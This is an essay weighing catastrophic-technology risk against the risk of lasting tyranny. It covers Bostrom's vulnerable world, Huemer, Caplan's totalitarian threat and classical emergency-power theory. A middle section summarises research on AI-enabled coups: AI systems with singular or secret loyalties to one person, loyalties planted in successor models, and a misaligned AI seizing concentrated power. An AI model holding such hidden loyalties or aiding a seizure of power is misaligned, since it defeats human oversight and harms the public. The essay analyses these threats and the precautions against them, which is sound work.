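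Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations might outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers no overall verdict, though readers often take the panopticon as a recommendation, and he says little about the drawbacks of surveillance because he thinks they are already well known. The reason supports only a power to stop acts that nearly everyone condemns, so it does not justify policing opinions. He suggests starting with better tracking of biological materials and equipment, checks on customers, and background checks for some laboratory staff, but warns that these would protect against only some of the dangers.

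Bostrom also notes that, under the hypothesis, the power that stabilises the world need not be legitimate. A dominant superpower that could impose a solution on everyone else would be enough. Anyone who wants constitutional government as well as survival therefore needs a separate argument for it.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, reached a similar conclusion from a much less sympathetic starting point. Huemer is a libertarian, and until shortly before he wrote the essay he had not thought there were any very strong arguments against libertarianism. He presented this one in the hope that readers could answer it. The title is a deliberate exaggeration, because he does not defend concentration camps or bans on criticising the government, only "a pretty intrusive state". His argument has six steps:

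1. **The future is extremely valuable.** If the population stays at 8 billion, people live for 80 years, and humanity lasts another million years, 100 trillion more people will live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of 100 million lives.
2. **Technology democratises destruction.** It becomes more powerful and cheaper to use, and people can turn almost all of it to harm. If this continues for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything.
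3. **Someone will want to.** Among 8 billion very different people, at least one will think it a good idea.
4. **Targeted restrictions will fail.** Governments cannot foresee every dangerous technology.
5. **Defences will fail too.** People cannot foresee every attack, and attacking is usually cheaper than defending. According to Huemer, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets during the Cold War that if they built missile defences, America would simply build more missiles.
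6. **Constant monitoring may be necessary.** Others must be able to step in as soon as someone starts trying to destroy the world. This applies "especially" to government officials.

This argument depends less on the enormous value of the future than it seems to. If one person really could kill everyone, the lives of the 8 billion people alive today would be reason enough for drastic measures. Counting future generations changes the conclusion only when the risk is tiny, and then the difficulties with very small probabilities return. It is hard to deny that someone would want to destroy the world. When readers suggested moral progress and better upbringing as remedies, Huemer replied that these make murder and suicide rare, but not rare enough if everyone has the means to end the species.

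The second step is much weaker. A technology can become cheaper and more powerful for centuries without allowing one person to destroy everything, and the same progress can improve defences. The argument therefore depends mainly on Huemer's forecast about technology and his rejection of every less intrusive remedy.

### Can anyone know whether the world is vulnerable?

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. It concerns all possible future technologies, so no number of harmless inventions would refute it. An invention that promptly destroyed civilisation would count against the opposite view, which he calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", but that evidence would come too late to help anyone. People therefore have to judge by plausibility, and Nielsen thinks their judgements depend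 heavily on their professional training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple ingredients produce astonishing effects, so the idea seems less far-fetched to them than to many economists.

Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fires do not normally start there, so the inhabitants do not know that fire is possible. But once their chemists learn to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, anyone can start a blaze that spreads across the deserts, because burning magnesium releases more oxygen from the carbon dioxide. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, the inhabitants could have learned nothing about the danger from the planet's perfect safety record. They also could not argue that an easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance, because inventors use understanding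 to find things that chance would not.

A long safety record limits how dangerous the average invention can be, but it can still leave a substantial risk each year. Suppose people have made 500 million inventions without drawing a black ball. That record would have at least an even chance of occurring only if the average risk per invention were no more than about 1 in 720 million. If people then made 50 million inventions a year, a risk at that limit would mean an almost 7 per cent chance of a black ball every year.

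In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) asked for data on whether small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs, computer hacking and other means. People in the technology world were warning of this trend, but he had yet to see a data series that showed it. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone today cannot kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors. On the index Sandberg used, an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

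The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 tests do point to such a trend in hacking, but not in killing. Hanson's criticism is a serious problem for Huemer, whose argument extrapolates from a steady trend. It is less of a problem for Bostrom, whose argument needs only one catastrophic invention, which past trends might not predict. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb, for example, from a graph of bomb damage up to 1935.

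Hanson also worried that "bad cases make bad law". It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that stronger government would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause. He thought anyone looking for overlooked benefits of more governance should also look for overlooked harms, and that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly.

### Would free inquiry produce the defences?

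Some defenders of open science and rapid progress argue that comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn is misleading because inventions affect one another. A good enough vaccine, for example, can make a catastrophic biological technology much less harmful. If every dangerous technology has a possible defence, they argue, people should research quickly to find it soon. A government that restricts a dangerous field may also delay the defences that research in the field would have produced.

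Suppose a new weapon brings a 5 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe until researchers discover a defence ten years later. The total risk is about 40 per cent. If all research went twice as fast, the gap would be five years and the risk about 23 per cent. If making and distributing the defence takes another three years at either pace, the risks rise to about 49 and 34 per cent. Faster research lowers the risk in this example but still leaves it high, and it also brings the weapon sooner. A defence may also have to work everywhere, because an attacker may need to succeed only once in one place.

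Some dangers may also have no practical defence. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group cause a catastrophe. He thinks people will probably discover some if science and technology continue under present institutions. Many would be dangerous only in certain conditions; for example, a pathogen that devastates one population may do little to another that is already immune. But he fears that some would defeat almost any defence, so the only protection would be to suppress the research leading to them.

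Nielsen also explains why markets provide some kinds of safety better than others. Sales of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, never recovered after several crashes, and rival manufacturers learned to build safer aircraft. Customers could see the danger and refuse to fly. The chemicals known as CFCs made refrigerators safer for their owners but damaged the ozone layer, which protects everyone. The damage took decades to understand, and governments had to agree the Montreal Protocol to phase CFCs out. Protecting people against pandemics is more like protecting the ozone layer than making aircraft safer, since much of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Free inquiry may therefore discover the necessary defences without anyone producing enough of them. Governments can address this shortfall by paying for the defences.

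### Are states the greater danger?

Huemer remarks that until now only governments have been able to kill more than a few thousand people. He means that technology will give individuals the same ability, but the remark also counts against his conclusion, because a government that can stop every plot can probably stop every opposition movement too. It would also have reasons to keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to rebuild its own.

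Bostrom accepts part of this objection. He notes that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. He thinks better domestic surveillance might make conflict between states more dangerous unless they had a reliable way to settle disputes. A panopticon could therefore reduce the risk from individuals but increase the risk from states. If it cut the first from 4 to 1 per cent a century but raised the second from 2 to 6 per cent, people would be less safe, even without counting the loss of liberty. Nobody knows the real figures, and the chance of such a system becoming a lasting tyranny is especially hard to estimate.

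When a reader objected that the state is itself an existential risk, Huemer agreed, but replied that this leaves open how to stop dangerous individuals. He is right, but defenders of surveillance still have to show that it is less dangerous than the individuals it is meant to stop. A government with the power to prevent a catastrophe also may not use it, just as governments that could tax pollution often subsidise it instead.

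Nielsen is "extremely hesitant" about the panopticon and suspects there are alternatives, but he does not rule out all surveillance. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens, yet seems to have done much less harm. He therefore asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He sees room for improvement because most surveillance systems have little outside oversight or competition, and rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives. The idea is still only a research proposal, and a republican would not accept a company's good behaviour so far as a guarantee.

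### Would narrower controls be enough?

Nuclear weapons are the best evidence that governments can sometimes control a catastrophic technology without watching everyone. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity. The American weapons designer Ted Taylor thought that a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to make for someone who already had the plutonium. The main obstacle is getting the plutonium, which is rare and hard to produce, so governments can guard it at a limited number of sites. DNA screening relies on a similar bottleneck at commercial suppliers, though one that is easier to get around.

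Controls like these stop working when the ingredients are everywhere, as in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario. Even then, a state could take measures short of a universal panopticon. In his notes, Bostrom mentions barring suspects from the necessary equipment, or requiring only people on a list of "heightened concern" to wear the tags. Both measures are severe, and a government could easily use the list against dissidents, but most people would remain unwatched.

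The case for watching everyone therefore depends on three premises, all of which must be true. Ordinary people must be able to cause a catastrophe with ordinary materials before an adequate defence is in place. The watchers must be able to recognise an attack in preparation and stop it in time. And the government must not create a comparable danger of its own. Huemer and Bostrom argue mostly for the first premise, but the second is just as important and very demanding. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to cause mass destruction and could not be deterred. In a world of 8 billion, that is at least 8,000 people. Suppose each of them made one attempt, and a single success would cause a catastrophe. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping them all, the system could have no more than about a 1 in 76,000 chance of missing each attempt.

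It would also have to avoid accusing too many innocent people. Bostrom imagines that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public might accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners, or one person in 10,000 worldwide. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 would imprison 8 million.

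Huemer rejects targeted restrictions because nobody can foresee every dangerous technology, but a freedom officer who doesn't know what the technology is may not recognise someone preparing to use it. If officials know what to look for, they can often control the material or the equipment instead. The main exception is a technology like "easy nukes", whose ingredients are harmless until someone puts them together in a particular way. Nielsen wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew of a recipe for ruin, though he expected that to change.

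## Could the protection itself become a lasting tyranny?

A tyranny that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) note in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both define existential risk to include dystopias from which humanity cannot recover, because they would also prevent humanity from fulfilling its potential. No tyranny has yet been permanent, so the risk of a permanent one depends largely on why past tyrannies ended and whether the same causes would work again.

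### What ended totalitarian regimes

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether twentieth-century totalitarian regimes fell because such regimes cannot last or because the world was lucky. He calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature, using a single party, an all-embracing ideology, police terror and control of the economy. He cites estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

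Caplan thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended mostly through luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only through military defeat, so a less aggressive foreign policy might have left him dictator for life. Stalin and Mao did rule for life, and their systems softened because of who succeeded them. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese farming. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms escalated until the state collapsed. These changes happened because the later leaders were unwilling to accept deaths on the earlier scale to preserve the system. Economic failure does not explain them, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death.

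Caplan argues that they lost faith largely because freer countries existed beside their own. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it falls behind and may become easy to conquer. Totalitarian rulers therefore had to choose between exposing their successors to outside influence and falling behind their rivals.

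This is a lot to infer from a few cases, and Caplan admits that the collapse of the Soviet bloc is only one. He also notes that authoritarian governments, which do not try to remake human nature, have been much more durable. Many make their citizens reasonably prosperous, so their officials can travel abroad without becoming demoralised. A government that took over a protective programme to keep itself in power might well be of this milder kind. It would probably kill fewer people than Stalin's did, but it would also be harder to outlast.

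### New technology and world government

Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer, although much of the argument about Bostrom's panopticon concerns surveillance. The later Soviet Union already kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to such a regime comes from secret sceptics inside the ruling party, so he worries more about technologies that would expose such people or stop them from becoming sceptics. Brain scans might reveal what officials think, drugs might make them docile, and genetic tests might keep independent-minded people out of the party. If medicine could keep a dictator healthy for ever, succession would hardly be a problem. He accepts that the effects of new technologies are hard to predict, since photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise.

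Caplan fears world government more than any other political development. A world state could stagnate safely because it would have no freer neighbours to be compared with and no rivals to overtake it. He expects any world government to begin democratically, perhaps through the merger of regional unions like the European Union, or through an environmental agency that gradually acquires power over national economies. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people against a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that if the democratic government decayed, there would be no free countries left outside it.

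Fear of catastrophe could speed this up. The writer Robert Wright asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which international inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this "best-case thinking". He concedes that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action, but he thinks people who believed past problems would doom humanity were usually wrong.

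Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25 per cent if only one country remains. Genetic screening for personality changes his estimate less. If it became cheap and accurate, he would put the chance at 3 per cent with parents still in control of it and 10 per cent with extensive government regulation.

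Caplan offered these numbers to make disagreement more precise, and told readers of the blog Econlib (2008) that anyone who feared for their own future after reading the chapter was taking him too seriously. If one ignores worlds with only a few countries, his overall figure of 5 per cent implies about a one in five chance of a single world state. Someone who thinks a world state much less likely can accept his reasoning and still arrive at a far smaller risk. The risk also depends on how much a particular treaty resembles a world government. An inspectorate that can count centrifuges but has no army or taxes does not remove the free countries on which Caplan's argument relies.

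### The stomp reflex

A crisis can bring tyranny closer without anyone planning it. In *The 'Stomp Reflex'* (BBC Future, 2021), Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued that rulers react to disasters by strengthening those at the top and restricting everyone else. He thinks they do this partly because they expect the public to panic. Disaster researchers have found that mass panic is rare and that people mostly help one another. Officials often panic instead, for example by sending troops into a disaster area. Kemp also describes a "Stalker Complex" of intelligence agencies and technology companies that gain data or profit from new surveillance, whether or not it works.

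He found many examples in the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments in 22 countries used drones to watch for people breaking the rules, and governments in 32 used soldiers or military measures to enforce them. Yet a scientific review he cites ranked surveillance and police and army interventions among the seven least effective of 20 types of measure. Taiwan, by contrast, had only ten confirmed deaths when he wrote. A health official there had spotted an early warning on an online forum, and volunteer programmers later built apps that showed which pharmacies had masks.

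Taiwan is a less clear example than Kemp suggests, because its government also used phone location data to enforce quarantine. Kemp himself supports lockdowns and travel restrictions if governments adopt them openly and democratically. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, also suspect that governments use natural disasters as a pretext to enlarge their power. Even so, a government that overreacts to a pandemic falls far short of Caplan's thousand-year state. Kemp's argument explains why governments' means of control tend to grow in a crisis, but something else would have to change for a later ruler to keep them permanently.

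### Ruling without soldiers or officials

Dictators have always needed soldiers to fire on crowds and officials to carry out decrees, and either group may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems more capable than the best human experts could remove this need and let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a few people could use AI to seize power. First, a leader might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leader, which the paper calls singular loyalty. Second, the head of an AI company might order the systems that do its research to build a secret loyalty to the head into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. An army might then buy robots that secretly answered to the company's head. Third, a few people might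 gain exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to take control of the army's machines or build their own.

A small part of an army can carry out a coup if the rest stays out of the way. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

An emergency makes this more likely. Davidson and colleagues imagine military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for what to do when the two conflict. In peacetime someone might insist on fixing this, but during a war or pandemic a government might deploy the robots anyway. The person who seizes power may also sincerely believe that nothing else will prevent a global catastrophe.

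Once in power, such a ruler could ignore strikes and replace even close allies with machines. Davidson and colleagues think AI could go on pursuing the ruler's goals indefinitely, which would solve the succession problem that undid Stalin's system. If the coup succeeded in only one country, others might still be able to end the regime. Caplan thought in 2008 that no country could keep a technological monopoly long enough to subdue the rest. Davidson and colleagues think very rapid progress in AI might give one country a large enough lead to do so.

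Their argument depends on AI far beyond what existed when they wrote in April 2025, and most of their military scenarios also need armies that have already replaced many soldiers with machines. AI's hacking ability has since come closer to what they described, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests show, though a test network with no security team watching it is a much easier target than an army. The report does not say how many leaders would want to stage a coup, and it argues that precautions could make the risk very low. Developers could train AI to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders test it for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to seize power.

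Davidson and colleagues also advise governments not to centralise AI development in a single project unless they must to reduce other risks. That exception could be large, because someone who worries mainly about terrorists stealing a dangerous model may want a single, closely guarded project, even though someone who worries about coups will want several.

### Citizens whom the state no longer needs

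People could also lose control of the state without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people influence governments not only by voting but also by supplying labour and taxes, which gives governments a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If AI does most of the work, a state can live on taxes from AI profits and will have much less reason to care whether its citizens are represented. Political scientists have long made a similar argument about states that live on oil revenue.

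Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human judgement will lose to one that lets AI decide, and governments face similar pressure. The companies that profit can then spend some of the money to influence laws and public opinion. In the milder version, people remain well off but have less and less say in how society uses its wealth. In the worse one, AI-run industries outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be global and permanent, and might even end in extinction. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

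The weakest part of the argument is the step from being unnecessary to being powerless. Pensioners no longer work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments court them. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and a society in which hardly anyone was needed would be new. Its citizens could still use courts and elections to try to make a government give back its emergency powers, but they could no longer put pressure on it with a general strike.

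### Five ways AI could enlarge a presidency

Alan Rozenshtein, an American law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, thinks the danger could arise before superhuman AI. His lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) describes five mechanisms that he believes are possible with existing tools or will be within a few years. Each removes a practical limit on presidential power that the law never had to impose.

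| Mechanism | What has limited presidents | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies were rare and came to an end | Constant AI-assisted attacks could justify a permanent emergency |
| Perfect enforcement | Officials could pursue only some offences | Software could detect and act on every offence |
| Information dominance | Propaganda took staff, time and money | AI could write to every citizen personally at almost no cost |
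| National security secrecy | Congress could demand explanations | Nobody may be able to explain a secret system's decision, which could take effect within seconds |
| Control of the executive branch | No one could supervise nearly 3 million employees | A model trained on the president's views could check every memo |

Perfect enforcement would make existing statutes far more severe without any vote to change them, because Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook minor offences. It would still be fair in some ways, since software might treat identical cases alike.

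The last mechanism gives the lecture its title. According to the unitary executive theory, the American constitution gives the president control over the whole executive branch, but in practice no president has had it. Harry Truman predicted that his successor Dwight Eisenhower, a general, would give orders and find that nothing happened. Rozenshtein points out that in 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their future in government. The same software could search their messages for signs of dissent. Caplan thought that a regime might need brain scans to find its secret sceptics, but reading everyone's correspondence could reveal many of them.

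Some of these mechanisms are less convincing than others. A president who prosecuted every trivial offence would soon enrage supporters too, and opponents could also use AI to write messages. Control over officials is a more serious worry, because a president could extend it gradually without asking Congress for a new power. Rozenshtein values the friction that independent-minded civil servants create, but that friction can delay a lawful quarantine as well as an unlawful arrest.

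Rozenshtein admits to being more confident about the problem than the solutions. Congress could make emergencies lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, require the executive to get its approval before deploying powerful AI, and create an inspector general with the expertise and security clearance to examine secret systems. But a president could veto these laws or classify the evidence, and officials who are supposed to review an AI's decisions may approve them without scrutiny.

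### The narrow corridor

A weak state also endangers liberty. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where the state and society are both strong enough to check each other. Borrowing Hobbes's name for the state, they call one that overpowers society a Despotic Leviathan and one too weak to keep order an Absent Leviathan. In the corridor between the two, a Shackled Leviathan can protect people without ruling them as it pleases. A country can stay in the corridor only if society grows stronger whenever the state does. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

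*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used AI to trace countries' paths through the corridor. It found that Britain stayed inside throughout, that China left it for despotism after 1949 and Iran after 1979, and that the Democratic Republic of the Congo remained weak on both sides. These results match the book closely but only weakly confirm it, because a language model may have learned the book's judgements from its training data. The paper also seems to place Mobutu's regime before the Congo's independence in 1960, but he took power in 1965.

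In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. They think AGI could push a society out of the corridor on either side. A state might use AGI for surveillance and control, or it might spread to private groups so quickly that the state could no longer govern. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III* treats the second outcome as the default, with slow governments breaking up or retreating to a few core tasks. Bullock and colleagues propose technical safeguards, regulation that adapts as AI changes, and institutions that combine AI with meaningful human oversight.

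The theory does not define the corridor's edges, so a legislature cannot use it to judge whether one more power is too many. It does suggest, as a rule of thumb, that when a legislature gives the state a new power to search or monitor, it should at the same time strengthen the courts, journalists or auditors who watch the state. Refusing every new power is also risky under this theory, because people who have lived through a catastrophe that their government failed to prevent may accept a much harsher government afterwards.

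### Weighing a catastrophe against a tyranny

Suppose, as an invented example, that a protective programme cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent but adds a 5 per cent chance of a lasting tyranny. If the catastrophe counts as 100 points of harm, the programme prevents an expected 4 points. The risk of tyranny adds an expected 2.5 points if the tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe, and 4.5 points if it would be nine tenths as bad. The programme therefore does more good than harm only if the tyranny would be less than eight tenths as bad as the catastrophe.

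People will disagree about which side of that line a tyranny falls on. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, in which case the programme clearly fails. Someone who expects tyrannies to collapse within a generation or two, as most of Caplan's examples did, will give a much lower figure. A tyranny that leaves most people alive also leaves them some chance of recovery, however small.

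The sum leaves out the privacy and independence that people lose even if the programme never goes wrong. If that everyday loss amounted to 2 points, the total harm would be 4.5 points even with a tyranny only half as bad as the catastrophe.

It also treats the two dangers as separate, though each can cause the other. If one catastrophe in four would lead to a lasting tyranny, preventing catastrophes would also prevent some tyrannies. The programme would then add a net 4 percentage points to the risk of tyranny instead of 5. Even if a tyranny were nine tenths as bad as a catastrophe, the programme would be worthwhile, because the added risk of tyranny would count as 3.6 points against a 4-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe. But a tyranny may also be bad at preventing later catastrophes. As Caplan notes, Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and people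 in such regimes are afraid to report bad news. He adds that these regimes can be very effective once they take a danger seriously. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who used AI to seize power would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI, one with goals of its own, to take that power.

The risk of tyranny also depends on how long the programme lasts. Suppose the 5 per cent chance of tyranny builds up over ten years, after which the original threat disappears. If the government keeps the programme for another ten years at the same risk, the total chance of tyranny rises to almost 10 per cent with no further benefit. Even a tyranny half as bad as the catastrophe would then add as much expected harm as a 4.9-percentage-point increase in the risk of catastrophe, so the programme would be worthwhile only with a fixed end date.

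Finally, the calculation compares the programme only with doing nothing, although a legislature can usually choose among several designs. Suppose independent courts and auditors cut the added risk of tyranny from 5 to 2 per cent, but slow the programme so that it reduces the chance of catastrophe only to 7 per cent. If tyranny is weighted at nine tenths of catastrophe, the benefit is 3 points and the harm 1.8, so the checks turn a bad programme into a good one. If they slowed it so much that the chance of catastrophe fell only to 9 per cent, the benefit would be 1 point, and the programme would again do more harm than good.

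## May a government break the constitution to save it?

Courts and auditors can control a protective programme only if the law authorises the programme. But an official may face a danger that no law gives anyone the power to stop. For example, a health minister might learn that someone has released an engineered virus in a railway station, and that it spreads for days before anyone feels ill. About 4,000 people passed through the station. The police can still find nearly all of them, and holding them in army barracks for three weeks would probably end the outbreak. But the public health act allows detention only of people whom a doctor has found to be infected, and no test exists yet. The minister can prevent an epidemic only by unlawfully detaining about 4,000 people, most of whom are healthy.

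### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic had a legal office for emergencies, the dictatorship. Two elected consuls normally governed together for a year. When a danger was too great or urgent for this arrangement, one of them could name a dictator, generally on the Senate's advice.

A dictator took office for a stated task. Most early dictators commanded armies, but some held elections while the consuls were away, and others hammered a nail into a temple wall to ward off plague. A dictator had almost complete authority within his task, even over the consuls, but very little outside it. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius, whose task was the nail ceremony, started raising troops for a war. The tribunes, who defended the common people, forced him to resign, and one of them prosecuted him the next year. A dictator also needed the Senate's permission to spend public money. Ancient writers disagree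 about whether citizens could appeal against a dictator's punishments. They often give his term as six months, but the recorded cases do not fit a fixed limit well. The firmer rule seems to have been that he resigned as soon as he finished the task.

Romans stopped appointing dictators after the war against Hannibal ended in 201 BC. In 82 BC Lucius Cornelius Sulla, who had just won a civil war, revived the office for himself by getting an assembly to pass a law. His task was to write laws and reconstitute the state, which covered almost anything, and he received immunity for all his past and future acts. He had his enemies killed, rewrote the constitution and then resigned. Julius Caesar first held the office for eleven days in 49 BC, to run elections. He later held it for a year, then received it for ten years, and early in 44 BC for life. A group of senators killed him within weeks, and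 Mark Antony then abolished the office.

In *The Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and Not Harm, to the Roman Republic*, a chapter of his *Discourses on Livy* (written around 1514–1519), Niccolò Machiavelli rejected the view that the office of dictator had caused Caesar's tyranny. He argued that Caesar had power because he had commanded armies for so long, and would have found another title without this one. "It is forces that easily acquire names, not names forces," he wrote. A lawfully appointed dictator could act without consulting anyone and punish without appeal, but only for a short time and against one danger. He could not take authority from the Senate or the people, or replace the city's institutions. Machiavelli also approved of having the consuls appoint the dictator, since they would resent their loss of power less if they had chosen it themselves.

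Machiavelli claimed that no dictator appointed in this way ever harmed Rome. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Romans began writing their history long after the earliest dictatorships. He also assumed that the people were uncorrupted and that nobody among them could gather enough money and followers to seize power, which was no longer true by Sulla's time.

Machiavelli would probably blame the legislators who wrote the minister's public health act. He argued that councils work slowly, so a republic without a legal remedy for urgent dangers must either keep its rules and be ruined or break them to survive. Breaking them may do good once, but people who get used to it will later use the same pretext to break them for bad ends. This is sound advice for legislators, but it doesn't help the minister, who needs an answer by Friday night.

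### Locke's prerogative

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke doubted that legislators could provide for everything, because they are not always in session, are too numerous to act quickly and cannot foresee every accident. He added that even a good law can do harm if officials apply it rigidly. The law protects an innocent man's house, for example, but someone may have to pull the house down to stop a fire next door from spreading. Locke therefore accepted that rulers have a "prerogative" to use their own judgement for the public good where the law gives no instructions, and sometimes even to break it.

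The station case resembles the fire, except that the innocent people lose their freedom instead of a house. Locke's underlying principle was that government should preserve every member of society as far as possible. That principle would probably support the detention, provided that holding people in the barracks did not spread the virus among them.

Locke thought rulers held prerogative only while they used it for the people's good. He repeated an old saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors treat their actions as precedents. A minister who detains travellers to stop an epidemic makes it easier for a later one to detain protesters by calling them a health risk.

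Locke then asked who should judge whether a ruler had used prerogative properly. He thought people can usually tell easily whether an action helps or harms them. But if they disagree with a ruler who also controls when the legislature meets, there is "no judge on earth", and they may "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resisting. He denied that this would cause constant disorder, because he thought people resist only when the majority feel the harm and are tired of it. Locke gave even a single wronged person the right to appeal to heaven, but a group as small as the 4,000 has little chance of success when everybody else feels safer because of its detention.

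### Schmitt's sovereign

The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that who decides there is an emergency matters more than what the law permits during one. In *Dictatorship*, Schmitt (1926) defined a dictatorship as state power used without legal constraints to overcome an abnormal situation, such as war or civil unrest. The dictator may establish normal conditions by restoring the existing order, as the early Roman dictators were supposed to do, or by creating a new one, as Sulla did. Schmitt had called these "commissarial" and "sovereign" dictatorship in an earlier book.

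Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the claim that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, an emergency too extreme for ordinary law to govern. He argued that legislators write general rules for normal conditions, and that these rules do not clearly apply in chaos. Nobody can list in advance every extreme emergency or the measures it will require, so a constitution can at most name the person who is to act. No rule settles whether the emergency exists or how to end it, so that person must decide both. Schmitt concluded that this person holds final authority in the state, even if this is not apparent in ordinary politics.

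Schmitt was right that no statute could have described this virus and this station. But legislators who cannot foresee an emergency can still forbid torture, require a second official to agree and set a date for everyone's release. The Romans also split the decision that Schmitt gave to one person. A consul decided whether the danger called for a dictator, and the dictator decided what to do about it. Someone must still decide whether these limits apply in an extreme case, as Schmitt could reply, but someone has the last word in every legal dispute, and few people conclude that a supreme court is above the law.

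Schmitt's theory suggests that if a court orders the detainees' release and the minister refuses, the sovereign is whoever's decision prevails. This may be a good description of power, but it doesn't justify using power or help the minister decide whether to detain anyone. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and in 1934 publicly defended Hitler's killing of political rivals. Posner and Vermeule, who want judges to defer to the executive in emergencies, later drew on his doubts about legal limits without sharing his politics.

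### Rossiter's constitutional dictatorship

In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), the American political scientist Clinton Rossiter tried to adapt the Roman dictatorship to modern democracies. He studied emergency government in Rome, Germany, France, Britain and the United States, and concluded that no government can survive if it rules out dictatorship when the nation's life is at stake. He observed that in a crisis power becomes concentrated in the executive, expands into areas normally closed to the state and escapes the usual legal restraints. A constitutional dictatorship allows all this only to end the crisis and restore normal times.

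Rossiter proposed eleven criteria for judging a constitutional dictatorship. The first four concern how it begins, although the fourth also applies throughout. The next three concern how leaders conduct it, and the last four concern how it ends.

1. It must be necessary to preserve the state and its constitutional order.
2. The people who will hold the power must not be the ones who decide to begin it.
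3. The government must provide for its end from the start.
4. Every emergency action must have a basis in the constitution or the law.
5. Leaders may not restrict a right or change a procedure more than the crisis requires.
6. Their measures must not be permanent.
7. The leaders should represent every group that wants to defend the constitution.
8. Officials must answer for everything they did.
9. The people who hold the power must not be the ones who decide when it ends.
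10. It must not outlast the crisis.
11. The country must return as fully as possible to its earlier form of government.

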